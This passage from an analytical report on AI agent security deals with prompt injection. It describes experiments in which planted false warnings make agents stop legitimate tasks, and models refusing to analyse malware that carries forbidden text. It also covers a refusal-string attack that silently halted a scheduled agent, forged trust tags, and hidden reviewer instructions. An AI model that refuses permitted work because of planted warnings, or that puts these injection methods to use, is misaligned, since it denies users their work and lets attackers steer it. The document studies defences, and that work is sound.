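A deployer who tested Gemini only on clean tasks would have seen no harm from the cautious instruction. GPT-5.4 looks the least affected, but this is partly because it completed fewer clean tasks when told to be cautious. The false warning stopped about 31% of the tasks GPT-5.4 could otherwise do when its instructions were ordinary, and 58% when they were cautious.

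The cautious instruction was to look for any warning, hold or flag and to stop if there was one, so an agent that stopped was doing what its deployer had asked. In one run, DeepSeek found that the file's own record marked it as approved with no restrictions, but still treated the planted notice as authoritative. The experiment is good evidence that a blanket order to be careful is dangerous when strangers can write warnings. It is weaker evidence about refusal training, which Xiao didn't vary.

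Agents may also respond more to forceful warnings than to real risks. Xiao described the same legal hold to the agents once as a forceful warning and once as plain facts about a court case. On seven document tasks, DeepSeek stopped every time it was given the warning but never when it was given the plain facts. This difference disappeared on a set of publishing tasks, so it may depend heavily on the type of task.

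### Checking the warning before stopping

Xiao tested a remedy in which the agent checks a warning before obeying it. Each record has a tag showing how far to trust its source. If a warning comes only from an untrusted source, the agent looks for confirmation in the official records or in the content itself. It stops if it finds confirmation and otherwise carries on.

The table shows how often the agents finished their work despite a false warning, on 15 document tasks and 16 publishing tasks.

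| Model and tasks | Ordinary instructions | Caution first | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, documents | 80% | 27% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4, documents | 67% | 33% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, documents | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, publishing | 69% | 19% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4, publishing | 50% | 31% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, publishing | 81% | 38% | 75% |

Checking was always better than blanket caution. But compared with the ordinary instructions, it helped DeepSeek, made little difference to Gemini, and lowered GPT-5.4's completion of publishing tasks. Much of the apparent benefit of checking therefore comes from not instructing the agent to be cautious about everything.

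An attacker might forge the tag so that the false warning appears to come from a trusted source. This hardly changed the results on the document tasks, apparently because the agents compared the warning with the official record. When Xiao altered the official record as well, the agents stopped at least 93% of the time. Stopping was right given the altered record, but rewriting a company's records requires far more access than adding a note to a file.

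Another test used files that did contain confidential personal data, along with an untrusted note warning about it. The agent was supposed to look at the data and avoid disclosing it, even though the note was untrusted. On seven publishing tasks, checking cut Gemini's leaks from four to one and DeepSeek's from three to two, but GPT-5.4's rose from two to three. On seven document tasks, DeepSeek leaked once with checking and never without it. These numbers are too small to show that checking causes leaks, but they do show that an agent can follow the procedure's advice about false warnings and still publish a person's medical history.

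Xiao, the sole author of this preprint, mostly ran each task once per condition. GPT-5.4 judged many of the results, including its own. When Xiao repeated the document tasks three times with GPT-5.4, the cautious instruction again sharply lowered its completion rate under a false warning, from 64% to 31%. Xiao also supplied the trust tags, which were correct unless deliberately forged, whereas a real deployer would have to find a way to produce reliable ones.

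Tests that count only successful hijacks miss this problem, because an agent that refuses everything gets a perfect score. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that some defences stop attacks by refusing so early that the agent is unusable for complex tasks. Ignoring planted text avoids induced refusals, but a model that does this may also report fewer of the injections it reads, as the SecAlign-trained model described earlier did.

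### Malware that asks to be refused

Attackers have already used this idea against AI systems that look for malware. In June 2026, a version of the Shai-Hulud worm, which spreads through packages of JavaScript code, opened with a long passage about weapons. According to the analysis quoted in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), the passage was in a comment, which a computer skips when it runs the program. The attackers probably included it so that a model would refuse to keep reading before it reached the malicious code.

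Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, gave several models a file containing malicious code. Claude's safeguards blocked the analysis however he supplied the file, and Gemini's blocked it through the API but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and recognised the attack. In some of the blocked cases, the model had begun to describe the malicious code when a separate guardrail replaced its answer with a refusal. The guardrail failed in those cases, and the model's own training may have been fine.

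*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, a small study from 2026, supports that reading. Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed weapons-related text and other inert passages as dead code or prompt injection in all seven tests, but it refused to work on readable code containing functions that behaved like malware. It also refused to work on harmless code in all five runs when the request mentioned security, and in none when the request didn't, much as the students' claims of permission had counted against them.

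Another trick used a piece of text that Anthropic had published to trigger refusals, so that developers could test how their software handles them. *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* (Frichette) reports that malware contained this text and that Anthropic had disabled its effect by May 2026. Someone also left the text on a Wikipedia discussion page that an AI agent read on a schedule. *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026) says that every run then stopped without an error message and that finding the cause took twelve hours. This is only an anecdote, but an agent that stops silently is clearly harder to repair than one that reports a problem.

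A refusal does little damage to a malware scanner if the software treats it as a missing answer, but it is dangerous if the software treats it as "nothing found". Cohen recommends sending any file the model refuses to analyze to a person or to ordinary analysis tools, which could have caught this worm without any model.

### When stopping is the damage

Suppose a hospital is running short of an emergency drug, and an agent has to approve the order for more. An extortionist adds a false recall notice to the supplier's product sheet. If the agent refuses to approve the order and puts it in a queue that nobody reads until morning, patients may go without the drug overnight. The extortionist could cause this harm without stealing anything or making the agent take a harmful action.

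The agent can't simply ignore recall notices, because a real one might mean that the drug is contaminated. Let q be the chance that the warning is true, H the harm from approving a bad order, and D the harm from delaying a good one. Stopping is better on average when qH is greater than (1 − q)D, which means when

q > D / (D + H).

If, for illustration, H is 100 and D is 25, the agent should stop only if the warning has more than a 20% chance of being true. If a pharmacist on duty will see the order within ten minutes, D might fall to 1, and the agent should stop if the chance is above about 1%. Refusing is therefore a much safer default when somebody will respond to the refusal quickly. Campbell and colleagues worry about the opposite case, in which an agent fails at a defensive task but reports it as complete.

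An attacker who plants many false notices also lowers q, so a warning from a source that anyone can edit deserves less weight than one from the regulator. The agent could check the regulator's list of recalls, as in Xiao's remedy, though a very recent recall might not be on it yet. It could also approve the order and ask the pharmacy to hold the delivery until someone has checked the batch and decided it is safe. The drug would then be on its way while the hospital investigated.

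## Controls outside the model and what they leave for refusals to do

A pharmacist who checks each batch protects patients even if the ordering agent has misjudged a recall notice. The software company could similarly protect its key by setting up the code reviewer so that it can't publish the key, whatever it decides. Premise 3 of the argument for refusals was that the credential thief gets what she wants only if the model decides to act. That decision matters so much only because the company gave the model both the key and a way to post it publicly. If the company removes either one, the thief won't get the key even if the model obeys her.

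Rescorla recommends planning for that worst case by treating the model inside an agent as maximally malicious, so that the harm it can do depends mainly on the tools its deployer gives it. David C similarly tells designers to assume that an injection can do whatever an attacker with direct access to those tools could do, and to put more of their effort into safeguards that don't use a language model. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers who adapt have got past twelve other recent defences against jailbreaks and injections.

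Good controls outside the model make better refusals less valuable. Suppose the code reviewer obeys one hostile instruction in 200. Over 100,000 attempts, halving that rate would prevent 250 thefts. If the company's other controls stop nine out of ten of the resulting actions, halving the rate would prevent only 25. If they stop all of them, it would prevent none.

This assumes that the controls and the model fail independently, which they may not. When Microsoft's researchers asked Claude for a key in a slightly altered form, the alteration got the key past both Claude's refusals and GitHub's scanner. A control that looks for the same warning signs as the model adds less protection than one that removes the permission.

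### Giving the agent fewer permissions

Microsoft recommends the Agents Rule of Two, a rule of thumb that an automated agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, reach sensitive systems or secrets, and change things or communicate with the outside world. The code reviewer does all three. To follow the rule, the company could take away the reviewer's key or send its comments to an employee instead of posting them. The company could also stop showing the reviewer strangers' code, but then the reviewer couldn't do its job.

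David C relays an even simpler rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't read the company's private code, so the reviewer shouldn't be able to either while reviewing a stranger's change. Hardy's remedy for the confused compiler had much the same effect, since customers could only pass on rights they already had. The drawback is that the reviewer can no longer check whether the change conflicts with the private code.

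The bank's chatbot can follow a similar rule. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving an agent no more access than the user it is acting for. The chatbot then couldn't access somebody else's account, whatever the customer told it. The bank could also have the fee-waiving tool check how long she has been a customer. Neither of her requests would then depend on the model's judgement.

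Governments now give similar advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access. It recommends expanding an agent's access in stages and checking permissions at each action, because an attacker can exploit an approval that the software granted at start-up and never reviewed. It also says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An organisation that followed this strictly would leave a hijacker little to steal, but it couldn't use agents for many of the jobs companies want them to do.

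Permission limits can also help a company notice an attack. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an injection, and a log of failed tool calls could reveal the early ones. For example, if the code reviewer follows the thief's instructions and tries to open a file it isn't allowed to open, the log will show the failed attempt.

### Planning before reading

Some agents need both private data and the power to act. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that once such an agent has read untrusted text, the text should have no way to trigger a harmful action. The agent can, for example, choose its actions before reading the text.

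They use the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, John Doe. An ordinary agent reads the calendar and then decides what to do next. If a stranger has sent the user an invitation containing hidden instructions, the agent reads them just before it decides. In the safer design, a model first turns the user's request into a short program:

1. Read today's calendar.
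2. Ask a second model, which has no tools, to format the result.
3. Email the formatted text to John Doe's address.

Ordinary software then runs the program. The stranger's instructions may well mislead the second model, but it can only produce text. The stranger can't add a recipient or make the assistant delete files, because those steps aren't in the program. CaMeL, a system by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, works this way. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), CaMeL also restricts where data can go based on its source, to keep untrusted content from reaching a consequential action.

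Such restrictions matter when the program has to get a detail from the data. Suppose the user asks the assistant to email whoever organised his ten o'clock meeting. The program is fixed, but it takes the address from a calendar entry that a stranger may have written. Software that tracks where the address came from could ask the user to confirm before sending anything to it.

Even in the simple case, the program guarantees that the email goes to John but not that its contents are true. The stranger can still change what the email says, so John might receive a false schedule or a note asking him to approve a payment.

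How much useful work this design prevents depends on the job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant would lose little, because the right sequence of actions seldom depends on what a message says. An agent that answers questions from a database would lose the ability to decide from its results whether it needs another query. A coding agent would lose more. In their safest version, it never reads third-party documentation, only a description in a rigid format that might limit function names to 30 characters. These are judgements from case studies, not measurements of completed work.

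A fixed plan can also fail without an attack. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) notes that a missing software component or an outdated interface can stop the agent halfway, and concludes that general-purpose agents have to be able to revise their plans. But an agent that revises its plan after an error has to trust the error message, which an attacker may have written. The issue title that fooled Cline's agent reported such an error. A separate check on the new plan would help if the checker had a clear idea of what the user wanted, but a request like "set up this program" is much less specific than "email John".

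### Asking a person first

A deployer can also require a person to approve important actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues regard this as good practice but warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. A draft email is harder to check through a voice assistant than on a computer, and a coding agent may ask its user to approve commands the user doesn't understand.

Hostile requests may also be too rare to keep people alert. If an assistant asks for 50 approvals a day and one in 10,000 is hostile, its user will see a hostile one roughly every 200 days. By then he may have stopped reading the requests. Requiring approval only for external emails would mean fewer requests, but an attacker could use an internal email to ask a colleague to ignore a security alert.

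Some attacks are hard to spot even for someone who reads everything. An agent can hide private data in an email using invisible characters. An employee who approved the code reviewer's comments would probably notice an ordinary key, but might not recognise an altered one.

The joint government guidance suggests that several agents approve moderately risky actions and that a person also approve the riskiest ones. People would then have fewer requests to read. But the extra agents offer less protection if they read the same planted text as the first agent, because it could mislead them all.

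### What the model still has to judge

Outside controls are good at enforcing rules that software can check, but much worse at recognising when an agent shouldn't take an action it has permission to take. The government guidance describes an agent that installs security updates and can write to almost any file. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it to.

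This example is weaker than it looks, because narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, and the same guidance recommends keeping agents away from logs. The problem is harder if the agent's job is to delete old logs when a disk fills up, because the same permission then allows both routine maintenance and the destruction of evidence. A protected copy of the logs would limit the damage, but a person or system would still have to judge whether a particular deletion is legitimate.

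In other cases, people use the model for its judgement. Rescorla mentions 18 research papers that contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to give a positive review. It is unclear how well the instructions worked. Isolating the reviewing model would stop such a paper from making the model send emails, but the paper could still get a better score than it deserves.

The table gives some tasks in which good controls still leave the model something to decide.

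| Task | What software can enforce | What the model still judges |
|---|---|---|
| Email today's schedule to the boss | The recipient and the order of the steps | Whether text in the calendar belongs in the email |
| Review a proposed code change | No access to the key and no power to accept the change | Whether the code is safe |
| Score job applications | One candidate's text can't affect another's score | What score this candidate deserves |
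| Handle refunds | A spending limit and a check against past orders | Whether the customer's explanation is believable |
| Answer colleagues' questions | Which files the agent can open | Whether this colleague should have this information |

The last two tasks also show why strict isolation can block legitimate work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss an assistant whose user tells it to answer an email with whatever information the sender wants. The assistant can't do this unless the sender's message influences what it looks up, but a dishonest sender can use that influence to ask for too much. As the work on contextual integrity found, the assistant then has to compare the request with what its user would have authorised.

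*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proposes a definition of a leak for such cases. Older definitions divide data into secret and public, which doesn't fit an assistant that is supposed to send some private information to outsiders. Under the newer definition, an injection causes a leak if it lets an attacker learn something about the user's data that the task wouldn't have revealed to them anyway. For example, a shop's assistant may tell a customer when her parcel will arrive. An injection that makes it reveal the same date causes no leak, but one that makes it reveal a neighbour's order does. This definition gives designers a clearer target, though it doesn't help with a biased score or a badly judged refund.

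Hardly any of the decisions in the table depend on whether a request looks harmful. Refusal training could help if the planted text in the calendar tried to turn the email to John into an obvious phishing message. Injection resistance would help more often, since it could also block a false appointment that looks harmless. Neither would necessarily catch faulty code or a customer who lies about a broken kettle, because the model can be wrong about those without following anyone's instructions. Outside controls therefore leave a good deal to the model's judgement, but ordinary refusals can handle only a small part of it.

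### Nobody can limit a private model

The software company can restrict its code reviewer, but the malware writer decides which tools the model on his computer has and whether it needs anyone's approval.

Rescorla therefore thinks efforts against misuse have to focus on its effects. For cyber attacks, this means securing the most important software and the systems that hospitals and power companies depend on. For chemical and biological weapons, it means restricting the materials and looking for people who try to buy them. These measures make an attack harder to carry out whichever model the attacker uses, and even if he uses none.

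There is less reason to rely on refusals against hijackers, because the deployer can protect itself in ways that don't depend on the model. Against an attacker who chooses their model, refusals may be the only control on the model, but that doesn't make them more effective.

Training has an advantage over permission limits because it comes with the model. A deployer has to understand the risk to restrict an agent properly, and many don't understand it. Cline's maintainers thought they had restricted Claude's access, but they missed a route to their publishing tokens. Better resistance to injection would protect careless deployers too, though less reliably than removing the access.

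### Who pays for a failure

A company whose agent is hijacked may lose money, data and customers, so it has a reason to buy a model that resists hijacking. When an attacker uses a model to write malware, most of the harm falls on people who didn't choose the model. The model's other customers gain little from its refusals and are sometimes hindered by them, for example when a model won't analyse an attack for a security team. One would therefore expect the market to reward resistance to hijacking more than refusals of misuse.

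A retailer still has some reason to pay for refusals, because it doesn't want customers posting offensive output from its chatbot online. Developers may also train models to refuse because they fear lawsuits, regulation or being blamed for a disaster.

Deployers don't bear all the costs of a hijack. Suppose a more resistant model costs a company an extra £10,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious hijack from 2% to 1%. A hijack would cost the company £600,000 and its customers £900,000. On average, the better model would save the company £6,000 a year, which is less than the extra cost. It would save the company and its customers £15,000 together, which is more. The company might buy it if it had to compensate its customers.

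It is unclear whether buyers favor models that resist hijacking. Anthropic publishes comparisons of its models' hijacking rates with competitors', which suggests that it expects some customers to care. But AI companies also publish misuse results, and they may publish both partly to satisfy governments. In the joint guidance, officials suggest that operators consult its advice on testing and design when choosing agents, but this is only evidence of what officials want buyers to consider.

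David C writes that SQL injection was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites used databases but few had dealt with the risk. Better defaults came only after a decade of break-ins and leaks, and he fears that AI applications will repeat the pattern. The break-ins harmed the website owners themselves, but evidently that didn't make them act quickly.

### What to measure and what to buy

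Buyers can't reward injection resistance if developers combine it with misuse refusals in a single safety score, so developers should report the two separately. They should also report separate results for planted requests that look harmful and for those that are wrong only because of who sent them.

Results with and without outside safeguards are both useful. A company that plans to use the developer's complete product needs to know how well the whole system works, while one that connects the model to its own software needs to know how the model behaves alone. Both also need to know how much legitimate work the agent completes.

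Developers of hosted models have reason to work on both refusing misuse and resisting hijacking, but they should concentrate their misuse refusals on abilities that attackers can't get from another model.

For open-weight models, training resistance to prompt injection is probably more useful than training refusals, because attackers who choose their model can remove the refusals, while companies that deploy the model have every reason to keep its resistance. If the developer is worried that the model could help someone build a weapon, the decision whether to release it matters far more than how often it refuses.

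Deployers should start with permissions, since they can change these without waiting for a better model. Microsoft advises giving each automated job its own narrowly limited key and watching for unusual use, so that a stolen key gives access to less and its misuse is noticed sooner. A company can then compare models for the decisions it still has to leave to them. A published hijacking rate is a reasonable starting point, but the uneven results of the INFUSE defences suggest that the company needs to test the agent with its own tools and instructions.

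Those tests should include false warnings. The joint guidance recommends that agents stop and pass uncertain cases to a person, and later advice on cyber defence from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) includes ways to interrupt or halt an agent. As with the hospital's drug order, both measures make sense only if somebody is available to take over.
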